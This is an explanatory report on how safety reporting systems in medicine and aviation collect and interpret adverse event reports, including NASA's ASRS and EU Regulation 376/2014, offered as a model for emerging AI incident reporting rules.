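# Adverse event reporting in aviation and medicine as a template for analyzing AI incidents

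## What safety reporting systems collect, and why AI regulators look to them

A safety reporting system gathers accounts of accidents, near accidents and side effects from the people who saw them, and stores them so that analysts can compare them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors, patients and manufacturers have filed such reports for decades. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 170 countries with an agency that collects them for medicines. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) puts the number that the main American drug database receives each year at almost one million. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require AI companies to file reports too, and the officials who receive these reports have to work out how to interpret them.

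Safety reporting systems are needed because testing before release misses problems. Drug trials enrol few people, follow them for a short time and leave out many of the patients who will later take the drug. A reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000.

Most of these systems grew out of disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Congress responded with a 1938 law that made manufacturers show evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, another law required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the government. Aviation's reporting system grew out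 of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ground on the same approach, but the warning went only to United's own pilots. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports from anyone who flew.

### Events, reports and near misses

An event is something that happened, such as an injury, a malfunction or a descent begun too early, and a report is a record that someone files about it. A patient and a manufacturer may each report the same reaction, while most reactions are never reported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells users of its public database that it contains many duplicates, that some reports lack necessary information and that nobody has verified what the reporters wrote.

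In medicine, the usual unit of reporting is the adverse event, which means harm that follows the use of a drug, vaccine or device, whether or not the product caused it. Someone who has a heart attack a week after a vaccination has had an adverse event even if the vaccine had nothing to do with it. This loose definition is useful because if doctors had to settle the cause before reporting, the database would miss the cases that nobody understands yet. But it also means that reports about a drug, however many there are, don't by themselves prove anything about what the drug does.

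A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because someone caught the error in time or because of luck. The United crew's approach to Dulles was one. Estimates for medicine range from 3 to 300 near misses for every injury. People also admit to near misses more readily, since no one was hurt and a lawsuit is unlikely. Collecting these reports can therefore help staff learn about a hazard before it kills anyone, but they then have far more to read and must judge what might have happened as well as what did.

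Writers on AI have not agreed on whether to count near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, includes "near harm" events, but the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, as does the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The paper reports no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses and raises a counting problem that aviation hardly has. A plane crash is a single event, but if a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to ten thousand people, that could be counted as one event or ten thousand, and the choice changes any statistics based on the count.

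### Who has to report

In mandatory reporting systems, the law names a party, usually the manufacturer, and sets out what it must report and by when. Other systems are voluntary, and many combine both approaches. For example, drug companies must report the adverse events they learn of to the FDA, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. NASA's aviation system is wholly voluntary. The government gives pilots who use it some protection from penalties, because few people will describe their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licence.

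Evidence from hospitals suggests that requiring reports does not ensure that they are made. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded anywhere a set of patient injuries that its own reviewers had identified for an earlier study. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events, which dated from October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 study, according to the trade publisher TechTarget. Of 94 events that hospitals did record, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Although 15 is a small sample, the two findings suggest that reports are lost at two stages, first when staff fail to notice or write down an event, and then when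 the institution fails to pass it on. A legal duty to report acts mainly on the second stage.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose a drug had 200 reports of liver injury last year and 400 this year. It is tempting to conclude that the drug has become more dangerous, or at least that the danger is growing. But the expected number of reports, leaving duplicates aside, is a product of three quantities:

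reports = exposure × event rate × share of events reported

The number of reports depends on exposure, the event rate and the share of events that get reported. Exposure is how much people used the product, measured in doses, flights or conversations. Regulators want to know the event rate, which is the number of events per unit of exposure. If reports double, any one of the three may have doubled.

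The usual estimate of the last term for drugs comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with those that had reached a spontaneous reporting system, which relies on people noticing events and sending in reports. The median underreporting rate was 94%, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Underreporting was only somewhat lower for serious reactions, with a median of 80% in five of the general-practice studies and 95% in five of the hospital studies.

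No single multiplier can safely correct for this underreporting. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions, but at 82% it represents fewer than 6, and at 98% it represents 50. The correction factor therefore varies ninefold even within the middle half of the studies.

Shalviri and colleagues write that health professionals report 2% to 4% of non-serious adverse drug events and 10% of serious ones, but they take those numbers from Hazell and Shakir and from a 1997 study, so these newer figures add little to the older evidence. A hospital trial that they reanalyzed is more informative. In that trial, a clinical pharmacist joined ward rounds, read charts and interviewed patients. The pharmacist's wards produced about 11 times as many adverse event reports as wards that left reporting to doctors and nurses. That ratio implies underreporting of roughly 91%, close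 to the older median, although Shalviri and colleagues rate the evidence from this one non-randomized study as very uncertain.

The reasons listed for not reporting are mostly ordinary. Doctors assume that the serious reactions to a marketed drug are already known, or doubt that they can tell whether the drug caused a reaction. They also fear looking foolish, being blamed or being sued, and they are short of time. In five trials with 21,655 participants, teaching sessions combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports, though the certainty of that evidence is low. More reports help the system but make its trends harder to interpret, because a training campaign can triple the count without any change in the safety of the drugs.

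Report counts also leave out exposure, the number of people who used a drug, so they can't show on their own which of two drugs is riskier. In an invented example, drug A has 300 reports of liver injury among three million users, and drug B has 60 among 200,000. A has more reports, but B has a higher rate, at 30 per 100,000 users compared with 10 for A. The share of injuries that doctors report can differ too. If they watch B more closely because it is new, and report 15% of its injuries but only 5% of A's, the true rate is the same for both drugs, 200 per 100,000 users.

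Spontaneous reporting systems for drugs generally supply neither correction, so the FDA tells users not to estimate from its reports how often an event occurs. But according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methods paper, analysts can sometimes make claims about rates for vaccines, if they know how often the event happens without vaccination, and for drugs, if they have good enough data on use.

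### What publicity does to the numbers

Publicity can sharply increase the number of reports a safety system receives, as a case in New Zealand shows. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, moved production to another country and changed the inert ingredients. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the hormone since 1973. Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, counted 663 reports about the new tablets by the end of August 2008, 622 of which arrived after newspapers and television took up the story in mid-June. Independent tests found the same amount of hormone in the new tablets as in the old. The Auckland region, where the local press paid less attention, had about 31% of the population but produced 16% of the reports.

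In the second case, the authorities switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage and 79 a month during the four months when a television news programme covered the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programme had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. One of the broadcasts announced that more than 200 people had already reported adverse reactions, and this announcement could itself generate more reports.

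MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. This is plausible, but the counts cannot establish it. If patients and doctors normally report 6 of every 100 events, news coverage that persuaded them to report 60 would multiply the count tenfold without any additional symptoms. A surge after publicity may reflect nocebo effects, real harm that previously went unreported, or both.

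Not every announcement has this effect. Hoffman and colleagues studied 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA safety alert. For 43 of them, they could also test a sham alert, a date five quarters before the real one on which nothing had happened. Between the half-year before and the half-year after, reports rose by 50% or more for 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 shams. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company that had built a platform for mining these data, so they had some interest in finding the data sound. The study also made a longer comparison, but its sham "after" period runs up to the quarter before the real alert and would therefore include any build-up of reports that led the FDA to act. Even so, the short-term result is hard to dismiss. A regulator's notice is a much weaker stimulus than patients describing their symptoms on the evening news, and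 an analyst who sees a jump in reports should check for television coverage before attributing the jump to the product.

### Judging one report and finding a pattern in many

In any industry, analysts use reports in two ways. One is to study a single report to work out what happened and why. For this they rely on the narrative, the reporter's free-text account. For a drug, they want to know how soon the reaction began, what else the patient was taking and whether the symptoms went away when the patient stopped taking the drug. The structured version of this judgment is called causality assessment. For a flight, they may want to know what the chart showed and what the crew thought the controller meant. One good report is sometimes enough to justify a change, such as rewriting an ambiguous instruction after a pilot explains how it nearly led the crew into a mountain.

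The other task is to find patterns across many reports, each of which may be unremarkable alone. Staff first code every report, assigning it to categories from a fixed vocabulary, so that a computer counts "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same event. Analysts can then check whether an event appears more often with one product than with the others in the same database, which is called disproportionality analysis. This method is popular largely because it does not require exposure data, but publicity and selective reporting distort its results just as they distort raw counts. At best, it produces a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and an event and is strong enough to justify investigation.

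When analysts find a statistical excess of reports, they return to the individual narratives, and the inquiry stalls if those contain too little detail to judge. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyzes drug reports from around the world, therefore ranks drug and event pairs higher when their reports are informative as well as disproportionately numerous. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* applied this method to reports about children and found several signals, three of which later led to additions to the product labels.

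### Why AI regulators study these systems

AI developers test their models before release, but like drug trials, these tests cover only the failures somebody thought to look for, under controlled conditions. In September 2024, just after vetoing an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars for advice on governing the technology. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), addresses "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. It recommended adverse event reporting, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

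They mainly argue that with incident reporting, a regulator does not have to know in advance which harms to look for. Developers know far more about their systems than the government does, and reports would narrow that gap. They also argue that reporting is cheap compared with other regulation, because a company bears the cost only when something goes wrong. This is truer for companies than for the agency that collects the reports. They cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years running a mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents and reviewing the reports.

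Bommasani and colleagues want officials to begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen the definition after periodic review, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports under trivial ones. But a short list of reportable harms makes it harder, at least at first, to catch problems nobody foresaw. Voluntary reports from users are meant to help catch these. Sidhu and colleagues cite some support for this idea from a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

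Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 reporting systems and reached much the same conclusions, but several of them also worked on the California report, so their findings are not independent confirmation. Both groups argue by analogy from other industries. The analogy has already shaped legislation. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents".

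## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, sixteen months after the crash near Dulles. Anyone may send it a report, though most come from pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and mechanics. At first it received about 400 reports a month. In April 2026 it received 9,881, half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter.

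### One report, from the cockpit to the database

In 2019, a pilot complained about runway 17C at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, where the LED lights set into the runway were so bright that they spoiled pilots' night vision just before touchdown (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). Every such report starts on the same form. A strip at the top is for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers. Below it are boxes for the type of aircraft, the weather, the phase of flight and the distance from any other aircraft, then space for the narrative.

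Pilots can submit the form by post or online. Many airline pilots report first to a programme at their own company, which forwards the report to ASRS. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted 254 of these programmes at 110 airlines and other operators.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In this first reading, they put the report in a broad category, look for any hazard that calls for a warning, and decide whether the report should get a full analysis. Each analyst has at least ten years of experience as a flight crew member, controller, dispatcher or mechanic. In 2023, about 408 reports arrived every working day, which required more than 800 readings a day.

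Less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for ASRS data. Figures in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Keller and Hooey, 2021) imply a share of about 12%, with some 212,800 records in the public database and 1.78 million reports received. The true share is somewhat higher than 12% because one record can combine several reports.

If a captain, a first officer and a controller all report the same event, ASRS staff merge their reports into a single record. The FDA's drug database, by contrast, contains many duplicates. Matching is easier for ASRS because its analysts still have the names, dates and flight details at this stage. An analyst may also call the pilot to clarify something in the report.

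This has to happen early, because ASRS then deliberately gives up its ability to contact the reporter. Staff remove the names of people and airlines and any flight details that would identify them, replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ", for instance. They return the date-stamped identification strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, and eventually destroy the original report. NASA then has no name to give anyone who asks, but an analyst who notices a pattern three years later can't question the pilots.

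Analysts code the selected reports in a fixed vocabulary, and after a final check of the coding, the reports enter a database that anyone can search online. The codes help people find reports, but most of the value is in the narratives. In one that NASA published in June 2026, a private pilot was accelerating for takeoff when a white pickup truck appeared on the runway ahead. The pilot had no room to stop and barely managed to lift off. An airport employee had let someone drive out to look for a lost hubcap. A code for "vehicle on runway" would let an analyst count this event with similar ones, but it would leave out the employee's decision, which is what the airport needs to know about. Researchers now also use software to analyze such narratives in bulk.

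### What ASRS sends out

ASRS has no power to correct problems itself. It sends its findings to airports, manufacturers, chart publishers and regulators, and publishes material for pilots and researchers. The volumes below come from Hooey, the program briefing and two 2026 newsletters, including NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

| Output | What it is for | Volume |
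|---|---|---|
| Alert Bulletins and For Your Information notices | Warnings to whoever can fix a hazard; the notices cover less urgent ones | More than 8,150 since 1976; 52 in April 2026 |
| Telephone conferences | Monthly discussion of selected hazards with the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents | About 36 items a year |
| Quick responses | Analyses for government agencies, usually within two to ten business days | 145 by the end of 2023 |
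| CALLBACK | Monthly newsletter of report excerpts | 557 issues by June 2026; over 1.5 million reads a year |
| Focused studies | Research on one topic, such as turbulence in the wake of other aircraft | 64 by the end of 2023 |
| Online database | Public search of de-identified records | Over 420,000 searches since 2006 |

Only about one report in 190 led to an alert in April 2026. ASRS issued about 156 alerts a year from 2014 to 2023 and has issued roughly 320 a year since then. It is unclear from these totals whether hazards have increased or ASRS has lowered its threshold for sending an alert.

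The complaint about the runway lights went to Dallas-Fort Worth airport as a For Your Information notice. The airport's operations office and the control tower then tested several brightness settings, telling pilots about the test and asking for comments as each aircraft slowed after landing. The pilots settled on a lower setting, and the airport made it the default. One report was enough to prompt the test, without data on how often the lights had dazzled anyone. The airport's reply, which Keller and Hooey reproduce, doesn't establish how much the glare had raised the risk of a bad landing.

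According to Connell, ASRS issued 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 replies. In 21% of the replies, the recipient had taken action because of the alert, and in another 11% it had started to. Together, these make up about 300 replies, or one for every seven alerts. In a further 15% of replies, the recipient had begun to deal with the problem before the alert arrived.

Recipients disputed the facts in 22% of the replies, which is not surprising, since ASRS doesn't verify reports before passing them on. Some recipients who never answered may have fixed the problem anyway, so one in seven probably underestimates how often alerts lead to changes. But the recipients were describing their own conduct, and nobody was required to check that they did what they said.

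### Why the regulator does not hold the reports

The FAA launched its reporting programme in May 1975 but asked NASA to run it, and NASA began receiving reports in April 1976. NASA employs experts on human error and, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots who admit mistakes.

The separation is incomplete because the FAA pays for most of the work, even though the reports often criticize the FAA's own procedures. NASA pays for the director, which Connell presents as a safeguard of the system's independence, and the two agencies renew their agreement every five years, according to a NASA (2021) presentation. ASRS does send the FAA the criticisms of its procedures, and two FAA offices receive every alert.

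Pilots who report have two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The second protection matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold. The FAA sets them out in its circular on the programme, which the NASA briefing quotes:

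1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or an action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations during the previous five years.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

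Pilots can use the strip that ASRS returns to them to prove they met the fourth condition. Because the finding of a violation stands, a pilot who has used the waiver can't count on it again for five years.

Accidents and crimes fall outside both protections. ASRS forwards accident reports to the NTSB, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. A pilot who is unsure whether some damage amounts to an accident therefore takes a risk by filing. Filing with ASRS is voluntary, whereas European law requires aviation staff to report many kinds of occurrence.

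### The October 2026 order on shared safety information

*FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA order of October 28, 2026 that protects information participants share voluntarily through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Unlike ASRS reports, this information comes mostly from organizations. The public generally can't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the protection can last indefinitely. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether members have carried out recommended improvements.

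According to Ryan, the protection does not cover material that points to a crime, deliberate lying, recklessness, drug or alcohol abuse, or some other misconduct. The FAA can also publish what it learns, without names or as combined totals, when it needs to justify a new rule or warn pilots and airlines. The order does not change ASRS.

The FAA had explained its reasoning in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). Participation is voluntary, and the agency expected companies to withhold sensitive information if it might become public before anyone had checked it. This is plausible, and the history of ASRS gives it some support. But ASRS protects reporters while still publishing their accounts, whereas the new order can keep the accounts themselves from the public. Outsiders will find it hard to learn which companies adopted a safety improvement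 and which ignored it.

### Why the counts give no rates

ASRS counts, like counts of drug reports, rise and fall with exposure and with people's willingness to report. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop is not evidence that the average flight became safer. The long rise since 1976 is just as hard to interpret, because ASRS has since added online filing and reports from airline programmes.

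The waiver probably also distorts the mix of reports, because pilots gain legal protection by reporting that they flew at the wrong altitude but gain nothing by reporting a confusing sign when they broke no rule. The choice of which reports to analyze fully distorts the database further. In 2021 ASRS fully processed every report about drones, hazardous cargo and COVID-19, so these subjects make up a larger share of the database than of the incoming reports. Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought it was useful for careful study of the narratives, not for counting events.

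Reports can fall far short of what instruments record, as a collision in Washington shows. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, writes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the agency examined earlier data and found that airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, about 1.5 a month.

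Radar data, by contrast, showed helicopters on two nearby routes coming within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month. A second automated system used a much looser standard, one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and recorded 390 encounters a month. The pilots' reports equal about a quarter of the first figure and less than 1% of the second. Neither fraction is a true reporting rate, because the periods and areas differ and many of the encounters counted under the looser standard may have looked routine to the crews. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which is needed to calculate a true rate.

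### Whether reporting made flying safer

NASA credits ASRS with a part in several industry-wide changes. One is crew resource management, which trains captains to use their whole crew and trains junior pilots to speak up. Another is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical moments such as takeoff and landing. NASA also credits ASRS with the beginnings of TCAS, the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and directs them to climb or descend.

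All of these changes also had other origins. The new crew training followed a 1978 crash near Portland, in which a United airliner ran out of fuel while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The cockpit rule followed a 1974 crash at Charlotte, where the pilots had been chatting during the approach. Engineers had been working on collision warnings since two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Accident investigators would probably have pressed for these changes without ASRS, but the reports could show how common the underlying mistakes were among crews who survived them.

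The long decline in accidents doesn't show whether ASRS made flying safer either. The accident rate of jet airliners had already dropped steeply in the 1960s, before ASRS existed. Since then, airlines have acquired more reliable engines and better flight simulators. In the mid-1970s, just as ASRS was starting, the FAA also began requiring equipment that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground, as happened in the Dulles crash. These improvements reached the same airlines over the same decades as ASRS, and no comparable group of American airlines went without ASRS.

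A researcher could compare countries to measure how reporting systems affect safety, since Britain set up a similar system in 1982, Brazil in 1997 and Singapore in 2004. But airlines there were also buying the same new aircraft and equipment. Fatal accidents are also now so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate a lot. Broderick reports in *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge* that commercial jets and turboprops had eight fatal accidents worldwide in 2025, when the fatal accident rate rose although the overall accident rate fell.

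NASA itself concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The evidence supports the narrower claim that reporting leads to cheap fixes for particular hazards, such as glaring lights or a wrong altitude on a chart. It is reasonable to think that some of these fixes have saved lives.

The Washington collision also shows that a hazard can persist after many people have reported it. ASRS and at least four other systems held reports of close calls near the airport, and the FAA's air traffic organization had at least some access to all of them. According to Homendy, its officials acknowledged missing the signs. An automated system had flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the FAA's reviewers, who looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision. They did not normally search the voluntary reports.

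Fear of punishment explains only part of this. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and the board heard at its hearing that managers often discouraged reports because these made their facility look bad, as the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* recounts. Controllers at the airport's tower, however, said they were comfortable reporting and had filed about 40 reports a year, but these reports were not enough to bring about a change. Investigators also found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army helicopter's unit, yet pilots in its brigade had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Protection from punishment may be necessary for a reporting system, but it was not enough to get these pilots to report.

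After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers suggested moving or eliminating the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. They repeated the suggestion in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying the term applied to movements on the airport surface. The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts on March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision.

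## European aviation occurrence reporting under Regulation 376/2014

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires aviation staff to report dangerous events and their employers to find out what went wrong. It has applied since November 15, 2015, and covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects them. Occurrences range from fatal crashes to loading errors caught before takeoff.

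A 2003 directive required each country to collect occurrence reports but did not specify how they should be used. Countries collected different information, and some withheld reports from the shared European database because they feared others would use them to compare safety records, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). Regulation 376/2014 standardized the reports and added a duty to analyze them.

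### Who must report, and by when

The duty to report falls on individuals. They include captains, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, the people who design, build and maintain aircraft, and the ground crews who fuel, load, de-ice and tow them. If the captain can't report, the next crew member in the chain of command must.

Regulation 376/2014 requires the reporting of occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists these in five annexes. Four cover flight operations, technical faults and maintenance, air navigation services, and airports and ground handling. The fifth is a simpler list for less complex aircraft.

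With a fixed list, a pilot does not have to work out whether an event is reportable, but the list can become outdated as technology changes. For instance, neither the regulation nor the list deals directly with cyberattacks, and the Commission's evaluation suggests filing them under existing headings such as "meteorological conditions or security-related occurrences". Every organization must therefore also run a voluntary system that accepts reports of any hazard, including from staff who have no duty to report.

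| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report the occurrence, normally to the employer | The individual | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Pass the details to the national authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the organization | The organization | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Send any preliminary analysis and planned action | The organization, if it has identified an actual or potential risk | 30 days after the individual's report |
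| Send the final analysis, where required | The organization | In principle, three months after the individual's report |

An authority may therefore first hear of an event six days after the pilot noticed it. Even so, airlines and air navigation companies complained to the Commission's evaluators that 72 hours was too short, and most industry representatives thought the three-month limit for the final analysis was also too short.

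The last two steps are the main difference from NASA's ASRS, under which airlines have no duty to respond to a report. In Europe, the airline must look for the hazard behind an occurrence or a group of similar occurrences. It must then decide on a remedy, carry it out, check that it works and tell its staff. The authority monitors this process and must intervene if the remedy is inadequate.

The regulation leaves the analysis to the people who know the aircraft, the crew and the maintenance history, but who also have the most to lose from an embarrassing finding. The 30-day deadline applies only if the organization's analysis has identified a risk, so an airline that finds none doesn't have to send its reasoning to the authority. The authority can still ask for the analysis, but it needs enough staff to notice which reports need further review.

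### ECCAIRS and the Central Repository

Every national database must be compatible with the European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS), which, despite its name, is mainly software. Its vocabulary for coding reports comes from ADREP, the taxonomy of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Because the vocabulary is shared, analysts can count a type of event across Europe without first reconciling each country's terms.

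Each report must contain a headline, filing details, the date, the place, a classification of the occurrence, the type of event, a risk classification and a narrative. If an aircraft was involved, the report also needs its model and operator, the phase of flight and any relevant weather. Under the regulation, staff may enter "unknown" when they lack the information, but should avoid doing so where possible.

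National authorities and EASA copy their reports to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering them in their own databases. By 2019, 31 countries were contributing. EASA took over running ECCAIRS from the Commission's research centre in 2020 and released a web-based version, ECCAIRS 2, that October.

Aviation regulators and accident investigators anywhere in the EU have full online access to the repository. Manufacturers, airlines, airports, universities and some others may request information but can't search the repository themselves. They normally get details only about their own equipment, operations or field of activity. They get other information only as totals or in anonymized form, unless they justify in writing why they need more. Pilots and controllers may also request information, but only about their own work. Nobody who receives information on request may pass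 it on without written consent.

Journalists and passengers are not among those who may request information. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with totals and trends, and may also publish anonymized reports. The public therefore mostly sees statistics, without the narratives that ASRS publishes. Part of a separate database of safety recommendations is public (EASA, 2025).

Removing names does not always hide who filed a report. National databases leave out names and addresses but keep the circumstances, which analysts need. At a small company, colleagues may be able to work out from those circumstances who was on duty. The evaluation also found that staff occasionally entered personal data in the repository by mistake.

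### Scoring how close an event came to disaster

European authorities send the repository almost 300,000 reports a year, so they need a way to decide which to examine first. The European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), scores reports by what might have happened, whereas ranking them by the harm that resulted would put most near misses at the bottom. In each score, a letter stands for the severity of the worst likely accident, and a digit for how close the event came to it.

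Suppose a controller clears an airliner carrying 150 passengers to climb through the altitude of another airliner. Nobody notices the error until the collision warning equipment tells one crew to descend. The crew obeys, and the aircraft miss each other.

To find the letter, an analyst first chooses the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas", which include fire, running off the runway and hitting the ground. In this example, it is an airborne collision. The analyst then estimates how many people could have died, based on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated or otherwise high-risk area. An airborne collision with more than 100 possible deaths gets an X, the highest letter. A collision with 20 to 100 possible deaths gets an S, one with 2 to 19 gets an M, and one with a single possible death gets an I. E means the accident could only have caused injuries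 or minor damage, and A means no accident was likely.

The digit comes from eight barriers that stand between an ordinary flight and an accident, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then judges which later barriers would still have been available had it failed. Only the barrier that stopped the event and the available later ones count, because the earlier ones did not prevent the accident.

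The table has two versions of the example. The analyst assumes that in clear daylight the crews could still have seen each other and swerved, but that in cloud they could not have.

| Barrier | Weight | Clear daylight | In cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | 0 | 0 |
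| 4. People noticing the hazard and acting | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | 3 (stopped it) | 3 (stopped it) |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Sum of weights** | | 5 | 4 |
| **Barrier score** | | 3 | 2 |
| **Risk score** | | X3, yellow | X2, red |
| **Numerical value** | | 1,000 | 10,000 |

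A fixed table converts the sum of the weights into a barrier score from 0 to 9. For example, a sum of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and a sum of 5 or 6 gives a score of 3. A score of 0 means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

Visibility changes the sum by only one point, but that point moves the event from yellow ("elevated risk") to red ("high risk") and multiplies its numerical value by ten. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether the crews would have seen each other in haze.

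Analysts add up the numerical values to compare categories of events. Because each step in the barrier score changes the value tenfold, one X2 counts as much as ten X3s, and a few very close calls can make up most of a year's total. The Commission's regulation gives no accident data to justify the weights or the tenfold steps. The totals are therefore useful for setting priorities, but not as a forecast of deaths.

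Scoring occurrences by their potential outcome can rank a near miss above an accident. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a comparison between two aircraft that almost collide in flight and a ground vehicle that badly damages an aircraft. The near collision carried more risk, although only the ground damage counts as an accident. In *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for EASA, Pelchen-Medwed (2023) suggests that accident investigators use red and high yellow scores to identify serious incidents they might otherwise overlook.

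The scheme binds authorities but not airlines, which may score their occurrences by another method. Since January 1, 2023, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required authorities to review these scores and make them consistent with the European scheme. The regulation provides conversion rules for two common methods and required each country to deliver its first report on the scheme's use on March 31, 2026. In *Rotorcraft Safety Landscape* (2025), a presentation on helicopter safety, EASA warns that risk scores can be hard to interpret on their own.

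### Just culture and its limits

To protect people who report their own mistakes, the regulation adopts the principle of "just culture", under which front-line staff do not face punishment for actions that fit their training and experience, while gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. It gives three protections, which also cover other people whom a report mentions:

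- An employer may not penalize staff on the basis of what a report contains.
- Governments may not start proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that they learned of only through a report.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the report as evidence against them.

The three protections do not apply in cases of wilful misconduct. They also do not apply if someone showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Whether a mistake was that bad is a matter of judgment, so a reporter can't be sure in advance of being protected.

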